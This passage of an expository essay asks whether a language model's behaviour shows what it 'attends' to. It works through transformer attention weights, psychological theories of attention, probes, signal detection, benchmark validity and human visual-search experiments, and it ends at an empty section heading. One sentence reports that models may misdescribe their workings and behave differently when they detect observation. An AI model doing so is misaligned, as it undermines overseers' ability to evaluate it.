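# Whether behavioural evidence licenses claims about what an AI model attends to

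## What it means to say that a language model attends to something

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, basing each piece on its *context*, the text or images available to it at that moment. When an answer conflicts with something plainly in the context, people tend to describe the failure as a human lapse of attention, saying that the model ignored the sentence, lost focus or ran out of attention. The word "attention" has a technical meaning in the design of these models and a much older, contested meaning in psychology. Someone who uses it to describe a chatbot's wrong answer may intend either meaning, or neither.

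*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple case in which small open models had to retrieve a value from a prompt. The prompt assigns the value "apple" to a label, KEY1, and then, after some filler, assigns "banana" to KEY2. After more filler, the model must give the value of KEY1. The KEY2 line is a *distractor*, an item in the input that is not the one asked for. With filler stretches of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), the model Qwen2.5-3B got none of 400 such prompts right. Across models and distances, 65 to 100 percent of the errors named a wrong value from the set of candidates, often a recent one, rather than no value at all.

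Whether the model "attended" to the first line depends on what "attended" means. A user who asked for KEY1 and got "banana" would probably say that the model wasn't paying attention. But at the shorter distance of 256 tokens, where the same model was already failing, Karim and colleagues could recover the correct value from its internal activity on 74 percent of the trials it got wrong, compared with about 2 percent for guessing. At the longer distance, the score rose from 0 to 399 out of 400 when they restated the correct assignment close to the question.

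### How a transformer uses its context

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a running vector called the *residual stream*, and later work has widely adopted this description. The stream starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, where it stays unless a later component cancels it. The numbers computed along the way are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, a final calculation turns the stream at the last position into a probability for every token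 in the vocabulary.

In each layer of a transformer, *attention heads* move information between positions, while a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Without the heads, the model could predict the next token only from the current one.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what a head computes. From the residual stream at each position it derives three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the stream with matrices of learned numbers. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

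score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing as the vectors get longer. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m)), where m runs over all positions up to i

Finally, the head adds up the value vectors, weighted by these shares, and another learned matrix maps the sum back into the stream at position i. Vaswani and colleagues write the weighted sum as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices. They exclude later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their shares zero.

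An *attention weight* is the share, between 0 and 1, that one attention head gives to an earlier token when it gathers information. Suppose that a head at the end of the KEY1 prompt scores "apple" 2, "banana" 1 and a filler word 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

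Because weights are shares, they depend on everything else in the context. Adding a hundred more filler words with a score of 0 lowers the weight on "apple" from 0.67 to 0.07, although its score hasn't changed and it still outweighs "banana" by the same ratio. A head's weights must also add up to 1, whether or not the context holds anything useful for that head. In the five small models examined in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), the largest attention weight at every layer fell on the marker before the first word of the prompt, so taken literally, the weights would mean that these models attended most to something the user hadn't written.

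The attention weight also doesn't show what information the head moved. Elhage and colleagues stress that one set of matrices determines which tokens a head draws on, and a different set determines what it takes from them. A head could place nearly all of its weight on "apple" and transfer only the information that a bracketed word appeared there. This is one reason researchers dispute whether attention weights explain a model's answers at all.

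There is also no single place to measure a model's attention. The original transformer ran eight heads in each attention layer, and GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Every head computes a new set of weights at every position. To get a single figure for "the model's attention to the first line", someone has to choose which heads, layers and positions to count and how to average them. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) contains a case in which such an average would mislead. The requests were for routine tasks but contained a false claim. When the model did the task and let the claim stand, its early layers put about 0.6 times as much attention weight on the claim as in the comparison cases, and its late layers put 2 to 2.3 times as much. Whether the model attended to the claim more or less therefore depends on the layer.

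Information can also travel in stages. An early head may copy something about "apple" into the residual stream of a later token, such as the closing bracket, and a head in a later layer may then read it from there. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that because every component adds its output to the same stream, any component can influence any later one, even many layers on. The last position can therefore depend on a word even if it gives that word almost no attention weight directly.

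### What psychologists mean by attention

In psychology, "attention" most often means processing some information at the expense of other information. Reeves (2020), in *Attention as a Unitary Concept*, treats this kind of selection as the foundation of the field since William James in 1890. Many accounts add that people select because their capacity is limited. According to *Terms of debate* (2024), a set of consensus definitions for research on visual distraction, people can process only so much and can direct their movements at only a few things, so they must give priority to some stimuli over others.

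Reeves expresses selection as a formula that multiplies a sequence of inputs **x** by a sequence of weights **w**, and the person then processes the product. A weight of 0 removes an input, a fractional weight weakens it, and a negative weight represents an input the person selects and then actively rejects.

The resemblance to a transformer's formula is limited. Softmax never produces a negative weight, and the two kinds of weight describe different things. Reeves's weights relate the inputs that reach a whole person to what that person then does, given a goal and some cost. An input with weight 0 has no further effect. In a transformer, each weight belongs to one head, and a token with little weight in one head may have a large weight in another head in the same layer.

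Psychologists disagree about whether attention is one thing and whether the concept is useful. James wrote that everyone knows what attention is, but Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue in *No one knows what attention is* that the term covers too much. Textbooks apply it to picking out one event, ignoring misleading information, searching for a target, doing several tasks at once and staying alert for long periods, and experiments can separate most of these abilities. Worse, in their view, the word names both what needs explaining and what is supposed to explain it. Some researchers call the bottleneck in human processing "attention", while others use the word for the means of coping with it. Hommel and colleagues would stop using the word as a label for any particular system in the mind or brain.

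Their complaint about circularity also applies to the KEY1 prompt. If the answer "banana" is the only sign that the model wasn't paying attention, then inattention can't explain that answer, because calling the model inattentive only restates that it answered "banana".

Kaldas (2022), in *Attention*, prefers sorting the meanings of "attention" to abandoning the word. His taxonomy has three main branches. Behavioural definitions describe attention by what a person observably does, phenomenal ones by what attending feels like, and mechanistic ones by the underlying processes, with selection as one group among several. He illustrates them with a well-known experiment in which people count the passes in a film of a basketball game and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. The evidence that they didn't attend to the gorilla is that they couldn't report it, and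 perhaps that their eyes never rested on it.

Kaldas treats these as behavioural *markers*, outward signs of something else. He distinguishes them from a behaviourist *definition* such as B. F. Skinner's, on which attention is the control of a response by a stimulus. On Skinner's definition, if the first line had no effect on the language model's answer, that alone establishes that the model did not attend to it. If the wrong answer is only a marker, the model may have attended to the line and still answered wrongly.

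Researchers still disagree about what attention is. Wu (2025), in *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis*, attributes much of the confusion to calling many different mechanisms "attention", when attention is what a theory should explain. In the lecture *Does Anyone Know What Attention Is?*, he defines it as selection for guiding behaviour. Buehler, in *Seeing Circles*, objects that cognitive science allows for selecting something to perform a task without attending to it. Zivony, von Bastian and Pye (2026), in *Measuring individual differences in the speed of attention*, treat attention as modulation instead of equating it with selection. Kristjánsson and Chetverikov (2025), in *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously*, see no crisis and point to steady progress in the field.

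Researchers can study language models without settling this, but they have no agreed sense of "attends" to borrow from the human case. Under Wu's definition, what the model attended to in the KEY1 prompt would depend on which line guided its answer, and attention weights would be at most part of the mechanism by which that line did so.

### Four claims in place of one word

The remark that a model did or didn't attend to a passage can stand for at least four different claims.

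| Claim | What it asserts | In the KEY1 case |
|---|---|---|
| Weight claim | Particular heads put high attention weight on a given part of the input | Certain heads give "apple" a large share when the model answers |
| Availability claim | Information about a part of the input is present in the model's activations | The residual stream still carries the fact that KEY1 is "apple" |
| Reliance claim | The model's answer depends causally on a given part of the input | A different word after KEY1 would have led to a different answer |
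| Capacity claim | The model can select or use only a limited amount of information at once | The prompt holds more than the model can use together |

Researchers mostly test availability with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Testing reliance requires an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the input or the model's internal activity to see what changes in the answer. For the KEY1 prompt, the simplest intervention is to replace "apple" with a placeholder, as Karim and colleagues do, and leave everything else unchanged.

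Any of these claims can hold while another fails. The 74 percent result supports an availability claim on trials where the answer was wrong. If the model would have answered "banana" whatever word came after KEY1, the reliance claim is false for those trials. The failure is then in the *readout*, the step that turns information already found into an answer. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) had already found something similar in prompts made of many key-value pairs. A probe on some layer could always locate the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model answered wrongly or reported that the pair wasn't there.

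High attention weight doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) tested models that read text from images. On questions they got wrong, the attention weight on the relevant part of the image still rose sharply in the middle and late layers and stayed well above the weight on the rest. It was modestly lower than on questions they got right, most visibly in one family of models. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) found attention weights that marked relevant facts the models' written reasoning never mentioned. One would expect the opposite combination, reliance with little direct weight, whenever information travels through an intermediate token.

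Even a claim that a model relied on some part of its input has to specify which part of the answer it is about. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer to a small algebra problem in which x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 equals x2 plus 46. The researchers had inserted 25,000 blank spaces before repeating the question. The answer correctly derives that x2 is 100, but a few lines later it concludes that x3 can't be determined because the value of x2 is missing. The early lines depended on the first part of the problem, but the conclusion apparently didn't.

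The capacity claim differs because it concerns what a model can do across a whole range of prompts. The KEY1 prompt contains only two assignments, and restating the right one made the answers almost perfect even though it lengthened the prompt. This counts against the idea that the model had run out of capacity. A model that handles two labels without error might still fail with five hundred, so the capacity claim could be true of it even if all 400 answers were right. Attention weights sum to 1 within each head separately, and a model has many heads, so the sum does not show that the model has a fixed budget of attention.

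Karim and colleagues express the gap between having information and using it as a ratio. Let V be the correct value, R the final-layer residual stream at the point where the model answers, and Y the candidate it ranks highest. The mutual information I(V; R) measures how much R reduces uncertainty about V. They call this the available information, and I(V; Y) the used information:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; R)

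The ratio lies between 0 and 1, because Y derives from R and can't carry more about V than R does. Estimating the available part requires access to the activations. For the used part, outputs are enough to set a minimum. With M equally likely candidates and an error rate ε,

I(V; Y) ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

where h(ε) is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is right. With 50 candidates and 26 percent errors, the minimum is about 2.3 out of a possible 3.9 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

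The error rate gives only a lower bound on how much information reached the output, so a high error rate doesn't show that little did. If a model always answered "banana" for "apple", "cherry" for "banana" and so on through the list, it would never be right, but the correct value could always be worked out from its answer. Mutual information also measures only association, so a claim that the model relies on the information still needs an intervention.

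### Sensitivity and criterion

Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions are also ambiguous, a problem psychologists recognised long ago. Suppose a model is asked whether the text assigns "apple" to KEY1, and the text does so in half of a large set of prompts. If the model often answers "no" when the right answer is "yes", it may be poor at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, or it may tell them apart well but answer "yes" only when the evidence is overwhelming. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well an observer tells signal from noise, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence an observer requires before answering "yes".

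Both come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" answers when "yes" is correct, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of "yes" answers when it is not:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas assume that the evidence on both kinds of trial follows bell curves of equal width.

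A model with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms has a sensitivity (d′) of about 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. Another with 50 percent hits and 2.3 percent false alarms also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about 1. The second model separates the two kinds of prompt about as well as the first but needs more evidence to answer "yes". It misses half of the assignments it is asked about, so it would seem inattentive to anyone who counted only the misses. The false-alarm rate is needed to tell a strict criterion from poor sensitivity.

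### What an outsider can observe

Studying a model with probes, attention weights or interventions on its internal activity requires access to its internal values, which the companies behind the most widely used commercial models keep private. Outsiders usually have only *behavioural evidence*, which they get by varying the prompt and recording the output, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The internal measurements relevant to the KEY1 case come from open models with a few billion parameters, far smaller than the systems most people complain about.

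Anthropic's *debug your config*, a guide for users of its programming assistant Claude Code, first suggests that when the assistant ignores an instruction, the file containing it may never have loaded. The guide describes a command that lists what the context contains. Any user can make this check, and it ought to come before any talk of attention, since a model can't attend to text it never received. If the file did load, the guide gives the likely causes as a vague instruction, a conflict with another file, or a file so long that individual rules "get less attention". It doesn't specify whether this phrase refers to attention weights or simply to rules having less effect, and a user who sees a rule broken can't tell the difference from the output alone.

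## When behaviour counts as evidence for a hidden process

A user who gets "banana" instead of "apple" knows only the prompt and the answer. How well that answer supports a claim about what happened inside the model depends on how probable the answer would be if the claim were true, compared with how probable it would be under some other explanation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* states that evidence supports one hypothesis over an incompatible rival if and only if the evidence is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of these two probabilities, called *likelihoods*, measures how strong the support is.

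In an invented example, a person or a model sees a series of letters and has to say whether the current letter matches the one two places back. Some trials contain a *lure*, a letter that matches the current one but is in the wrong position, such as three places back. Most of the errors are wrong "yes" answers on trials with lures. One possible explanation is *interference*, in which competing items disrupt the use of the right one and reduce accuracy.

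| Explanation | Probability that errors cluster on lures (invented) |
|---|---|
| Attention went to the wrong item | 0.8 |
| Attention went to the right item, but interference spoiled the answer | 0.8 |
| Nothing stayed in memory | 0.1 |

The errors favour each of the first two explanations over the third by eight to one. They are equally likely under the first two, so they can't help decide between them, and neither could a hundred more errors of the same kind. Only an observation that is more likely under one of the two than under the other could help. Suppose that swapping the correct letter for another would change the errors with probability 0.6 under interference but 0.1 if attention had gone to the wrong item. Observing that change would favour interference by six to one.

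The ratio alone doesn't determine how probable an explanation is, because that also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. Someone who initially thought an empty memory was twenty times as probable as misdirected attention should still think it two and a half times as probable after seeing the errors.

One can also ask where a number like 0.8 comes from. Classical statisticians reject the law of likelihood, and "likelihoodists", who accept it, apply it only to hypotheses that assign precise probabilities to the data. The hypothesis that attention went to the wrong item assigns no such probabilities until someone adds an account of how items are selected, how long they last in memory and how the answer is produced. Even detailed accounts can make the same predictions. Psychologists have long known that a model that processes items one at a time can predict the same response times as one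 that processes them together.

### Does behaviour need a theory behind it?

Some researchers go further and treat behaviour as no evidence for a cognitive capacity, such as understanding language, unless theory gives a reason to expect that capacity. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, calls this rule the overattribution heuristic. It is meant to guard against the human tendency to attribute minds too readily. He finds it in the work of Bender and Koller, who think models lack the necessary connection between words and the things they refer to ("symbol grounding"), and in that of Marcus, who thinks they lack the necessary kind of symbolic representation.

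Let H be the claim that a system has the capacity, E that it passes a behavioural test, and A that it has the theoretical feature. The symbol ¬ means "not". Rushing first dismisses a crude version of the rule, on which failure lowers the probability of H but success never raises it. A person's probability before a test should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have afterwards, so if failure would lower it, success has to raise it. His more charitable version has four conditions:

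1. P(H | E) = P(H). Taken alone, success leaves the probability of the capacity unchanged.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). In a system with the feature, success raises it.
3. P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A). In a system without the feature, failure lowers it.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Among systems that succeed, the feature makes the capacity more probable.

Together these entail P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E), so a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. To see why, write the probability of the capacity after success as an average over systems with and without the feature:

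P(H | E) = P(H | E, A) P(A | E) + P(H | E, ¬A) P(¬A | E)

The same equation holds for failure, with ¬E in place of E. Condition 1 makes the two averages equal, but conditions 2 and 3 make both probabilities in the average higher after success than after failure. The averages can therefore be equal only if success shifts weight towards the lower of its two probabilities, which by condition 4 is the one for systems without the feature.

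Suppose, for example, that the probability of the capacity is 0.9 after success and 0.6 after failure if the feature is present, and 0.3 after success and 0.1 after failure if it is absent. If the feature has probability 0.2 after success, the capacity's average probability after success is 0.42. The average after failure is also 0.42 only if the feature has probability 0.64 after failure.

Rushing calls this result absurd because it would mean that a trash can's failure to answer questions makes it more likely to have symbol grounding. His verdict relies on a causal chain that he thinks the sceptics also accept, in which the feature helps to produce the capacity and the capacity produces the behaviour. Success should then count in favour of the feature. The four conditions fit a *collider* instead, in which two independent causes have a common effect. He illustrates this with two coins and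 a bell that rings if either lands heads. The tosses are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows that the other coin shows heads. In the heuristic, the behaviour and the capacity are like the coins, and the theoretical feature is like the bell.

The proof is sound, but Rushing overlooks one way of resisting it. He assumes that anyone who rejects condition 3 must say that failure *raises* the probability of the capacity in a system without the feature. A sceptic could say that behaviour makes no difference in such a system, because understanding without grounding is impossible. The rule still fails, because even if both probabilities of the capacity without the feature are set to zero in the example, the feature is one and a half times as probable after failure as after success.

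His argument against a weaker rule, that success provides *very little* evidence, is less secure. He defines "very little" as a small difference ε between P(H | E) and P(H), from which it follows that

P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E) = ε / P(¬E)

Rushing argues that if the right-hand side is close to zero, the old absurdity returns in most cases. If it isn't, P(¬E) must be tiny, which would mean that almost everything passes the test.

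A difference in probability can be small simply because the capacity was improbable to begin with. A sceptic might give a model one chance in a thousand of understanding language and think understanding almost impossible without grounding. If the model's success is eight times as probable with understanding as without it, that success raises the probability of understanding from 0.001 to only about 0.008. The odds have still grown eightfold, and the success still counts in favour of grounding. Rushing's second proposition allows for this case, where behaviour makes almost no difference in systems that lack the feature. He thinks such cases are rare, but a sceptic may well think language models are one of them.

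So the strict rule fails, but a sceptic can coherently start with very low confidence that the model understands. Four independent successes of that strength would then bring the sceptic's odds to about four to one in favour of understanding.

A better reason for caution is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) illustrates this with two clocks. Knowing that one is digital inside doesn't show that the other is. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level performance. Its main case is Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Because this training rewarded agreement with people's choices, Centaur was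 likely to agree with them well whatever its mechanism. Da Pelo and colleagues also found that other language models, given only a description of a standard learning task, could match people's choices on it about as well as Centaur did. Centaur's success is therefore only weak evidence that it works the way people do, though these findings don't show that it works differently.

One response is to claim less. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) judges claims about a model's beliefs only by how well they predict its behaviour, and grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the model believes anything.

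### Do internal findings need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that findings about a model's internals, like findings about its behaviour, can fit rival explanations. Researchers have trained probes on activations from sentences labelled true or false, and some take a probe's success on new sentences as a sign that the model has beliefs. But people also *accept* things they don't believe, as a lawyer may take a client's innocence for granted during a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay stable across contexts, while acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A probe could succeed whether the model has beliefs or only acceptances. Friedman and Duede say researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does to distinguish the two.

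Krakauer and colleagues describe a parallel case in a 2017 paper on neuroscience. Some weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming one another. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. They learned only by watching the fish catch prey that such broad signals mostly serve communication, while prey produces narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

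The fish example is a good reason to let behaviour guide the search for mechanisms. The belief example supports a slightly different idea, that researchers should test under varied conditions. They could do that with the probe itself by checking whether its readings shift with the stakes. Friedman and Duede call internal methods inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily", but they don't dismiss them. They also acknowledge that models often misdescribe their own workings and may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. Varied behaviour is therefore not a neutral way to decide between accounts of what a model attended to.

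### What a test score measures

Most behavioural evidence about models comes as scores on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) separates these scores from the capabilities they are supposed to indicate. Psychologists call the thing they want to measure a *construct*, and *construct validity* is the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity.

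Two standard checks are that tests of the same construct should agree with one another (*convergent validity*) and that they should agree less with tests of something else (*discriminant validity*). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models by comparing how each benchmark ranked the models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with one another. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

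Desai and colleagues didn't separate out general ability, which could make tests agree even if they measured different things. Similarly, Kearns found that larger models do better on so many benchmarks that a supposed capability extracted from the scores may largely reflect size. If two tests of "attention" ranked models alike, the agreement could come from size, general ability or the answer format.

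Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, proposes a "dual-validity framework" for judging both what a score means and whether a study justifies a causal conclusion. The framework requires stronger evidence for stronger claims.

| What a researcher does with the output | What the researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| Uses it as a tool, for example to classify text | It is accurate by a known standard and stable when the prompt's wording changes |
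| Describes the model's behaviour in psychological terms | The test measures what the label implies, and the testing conditions didn't create the pattern |
| Treats it as a simulation of human responses | It also matches human data, across changes of format, task and population |
| Treats the model as an account of human cognition | The model's internal processes also tell us something about human ones |

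Calling a model inattentive requires a psychological construct, while reporting that it gave the wrong value for KEY1 does not. To claim that the model internally selected the wrong line, one needs what Lin calls *response process* evidence, which shows that the answers come from the process the interpretation assumes. Lin also cites a stricter causal standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the system has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score. A score alone can't establish either condition.

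Many measurements of language models are too unstable to count as evidence for a hidden process. In one experiment Lin describes, relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences. Instability also limits how strongly a test can correlate with an outcome, even one measured perfectly. If repeated administrations of the test correlate at only 0.40, that limit is √0.40, or about 0.63.

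### Performance and competence

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define *performance* as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and *competence* as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while one who knows the material but panics performs badly despite having it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that a single test, whether passed or failed, doesn't establish whether a language model has a capacity.

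*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks of visual understanding with the images removed. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on average, and often described images they had never received. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image-reading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model used the image, although these results don't show that models ignore images when they have them.

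A habitual answer can also look like ability. Lin describes an experiment in which LLaMA2-70B outperformed people at recognising social blunders. The test rewarded saying that a character didn't know something, and the model tended to say so even when the researchers added stories that implied the character did know. In signal detection terms, the original score reflected the model's criterion more than its sensitivity.

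Failure on a test can mislead in the same way. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares easier and harder ways of testing the same abilities. To test grammar, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or check which one the model assigns the higher probability. Models often score higher with the second method because they don't have to interpret a request for a judgment and answer with a number. Across four kinds of task, the extra demands lowered scores, most of all in models with fewer parameters and less training data.

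The required format of an answer can make a test harder. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1 percent of benchmarks at least partly used structured formats such as JSON, a notation for data, which can be difficult for models to produce. Lin recounts a dispute over puzzles that seemed to show a basic limit on models' reasoning. A critic pointed out that some solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, hit limits on output length, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

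A model may also not have understood the task. This possibility matters for the N-back test, the real counterpart of the invented letter task. Millière and Rathkopf describe an earlier comparison in which people beat language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

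Researchers could blame any failure on auxiliary demands, so an explanation of this kind needs its own testable prediction. If the format caused the failure, an easier format should improve the score, and a score that stays low weakens the explanation. The easier format must still test the intended ability, and researchers can disagree about what that ability includes. Millière and Rathkopf discuss analogy puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet. Some researchers concluded from models' poor scores that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Others replied that the puzzles also required counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without a programming tool.

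The same issue arises with the KEY1 prompt, which restated the correct assignment near the question. Scores were almost perfect, so the model could understand the request and answer in the right form. But with the assignment restated, the model no longer had to retrieve the value from far back in the prompt, past a more recent distractor. The improvement therefore rules out a problem with the format but doesn't show that the model could have found the original line under better conditions.

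## How psychologists infer limits of attention from human performance

People also make more mistakes as a task gives them more to deal with, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether this shows a limit on attention. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, suggests that the philosopher William Hamilton may have been the first to look for evidence of such a limit, in work published in 1859. Hamilton tossed dice onto his desk and tried to judge the number of dots at a glance, to find out how many things the mind could grasp at once. Later researchers realised that scores can fall even when attention has no limit, and they developed methods for distinguishing limited from unlimited attention.

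### Why more items mean more errors

A *set-size effect* is a decline in speed or accuracy as the number of items grows. In a visual search experiment, people look for a target among distractors. Adding distractors often barely slows them when a single feature distinguishes the target, as with a tilted line among upright ones. It slows them considerably when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, as with a long tilted line among short tilted lines and long upright ones. In 1980 Treisman and Gelade attributed this difference to a limit of attention. In their account, people register single features everywhere at once but have to attend to one place at a time to combine them.

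A set-size effect can arise without any such limit. Suppose that an observer has to say which of M locations holds the target. Each location produces an internal reading of how much its contents resemble the target, and random noise pushes every reading up or down. The readings from distractors follow the standard bell curve, centred on 0, while the target's reading follows the same curve shifted up by the sensitivity, d′. The observer picks the location with the highest reading, and is right if the target's reading beats all M − 1 distractor readings:

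P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

The term φ(x − d′) is the probability density of a target reading of x, and Φ(x) is the probability that one distractor reads lower than x. If the noise is independent at each location, the probability that all M − 1 distractors read lower is Φ(x)^(M − 1). For example, if d′ is 2 and the target reads 2, each distractor has a 0.977 probability of reading lower, and the probability that seven distractors all do is 0.977⁷, or about 0.85. Averaging over all target readings gives about 92 percent correct with two locations, 82 percent with four and 71 percent with eight.

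This observer processes each item equally well regardless of how many there are, since d′ stays at 2. Accuracy falls because every extra distractor is another chance for noise to produce a reading higher than the target's. The chance of guessing correctly also falls, from one in two with two locations to one in eight with eight.

An observer with a real capacity limit would do even worse. Suppose each reading is the average of many samples, and the observer can take only a fixed number of samples in total. Doubling the number of items then halves the samples per item, which divides d′ by √2. If d′ is 2 with two items, it drops to 1.41 with four and to 1 with eight.

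| Number of items | Correct, unlimited capacity | Correct, fixed capacity shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 92% |
| 4 | 82% | 68% |
| 8 | 71% | 39% |

A fall from 92 to 71 percent is therefore not evidence of a capacity limit in this task, but a fall to 39 percent would be.

Eckstein, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *A signal detection model predicts the effects of set size*, applied the same reasoning to searches for combinations of features. They modelled experiments in which people see two brief displays and say which one contains the target. The displays are too brief for eye movements, and guessing succeeds half the time however many distractors there are. In the model, the observer compares the highest reading from each display and chooses the display with the higher one.

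The predicted decline in accuracy depends heavily on how easily the observer can tell a target from a single distractor, measured as d′. At a d′ of 4.5, extra distractors make almost no difference, while at 2.0 they clearly lower accuracy. So accuracy can fall steeply in one task and stay flat in another only because the distractors in the first resemble the target more.

This offers another explanation of why combinations are harder to find. Each distractor in such a search differs from the target in only one feature. An observer who adds up the evidence from both features therefore gets noise from both but a useful difference from only one, so the target stands out less. Eckstein and colleagues found that a model of this type, with no step in which attention moves to one place at a time, accurately predicted how people's accuracy declined in searches involving contrast and orientation.

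Palmer and others had already obtained similar results for targets defined by a single property, such as brightness, colour or size. *The psychophysics of visual search* (2000) tested several theories against the effects of six experimental changes, including the number of items, their similarity and the observer's response bias. The results fitted signal detection theory in almost all cases, but did not fit "high threshold" theory, in which an observer either detects the target or guesses, and a distractor never produces a false signal.

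Visual search may still have a capacity limit. *Set-size effects for sampled shapes* measured how much larger the difference between target and distractors has to become as items are added. Models with noise but no capacity limit predict a slope of about 0.20 to 0.35, and models with limited capacity predict about 1. The slope was about 1.1 when the elements had random orientations, which is far too steep for noise alone, and lower when they were aligned or parallel. But random orientations may prevent people from grouping neighbouring elements, so the steep slope need not reflect a limit of attention.

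### Showing items together or in turn

Another method does not require estimating how much noise should reduce accuracy. The researcher shows the same items either all at once or in successive groups, giving each item the same exposure time. The observer judges the same number of items in both conditions, so noise has the same number of chances to cause an error. Only the number of items to process at one time differs. Accuracy should be the same in both conditions if capacity is unlimited, and higher with successive groups if it is limited. Having to remember the earlier items would, if anything, reduce that advantage.

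Scharff, Palmer and Moore, in *Extending the simultaneous-sequential paradigm to measure perceptual capacity for features and words*, found no sign of a limit when people compared contrasts, but when people sorted words into categories, the results were close to those expected from an observer with a fixed capacity. *Evidence of fixed capacity in visual object categorization* (2011) reports results consistent with a fixed capacity for categorising objects, such as a moose or a squirrel. So people seem to have a limit on recognising words and objects, though not on every visual task.

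Comparing how well people do with items shown in turn and items shown all at once can't show how the limit works. Popovkina (2021) points out that people would do better with items shown in turn if they processed one item at a time, but also if they processed several together, each less well.

*Simultaneous cortical responses to multiple written words* (Chauhan, McCook and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with brain scans. The 21 participants watched rapid streams of illegible letter-like shapes and reported whether zero, one or two real words had appeared. They were slower and less accurate when two words appeared together than when one followed the other, and in 94 percent of their errors on simultaneous pairs, they reported only one word. Yet the average response in the brain's reading areas was the same in both conditions. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that these areas can detect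 two strings of letters at once, but that the words interfere with each other when the reader tries to recognise them. The behavioural results alone are equally consistent with participants failing to detect the word they didn't report.

### Resources and dual tasks

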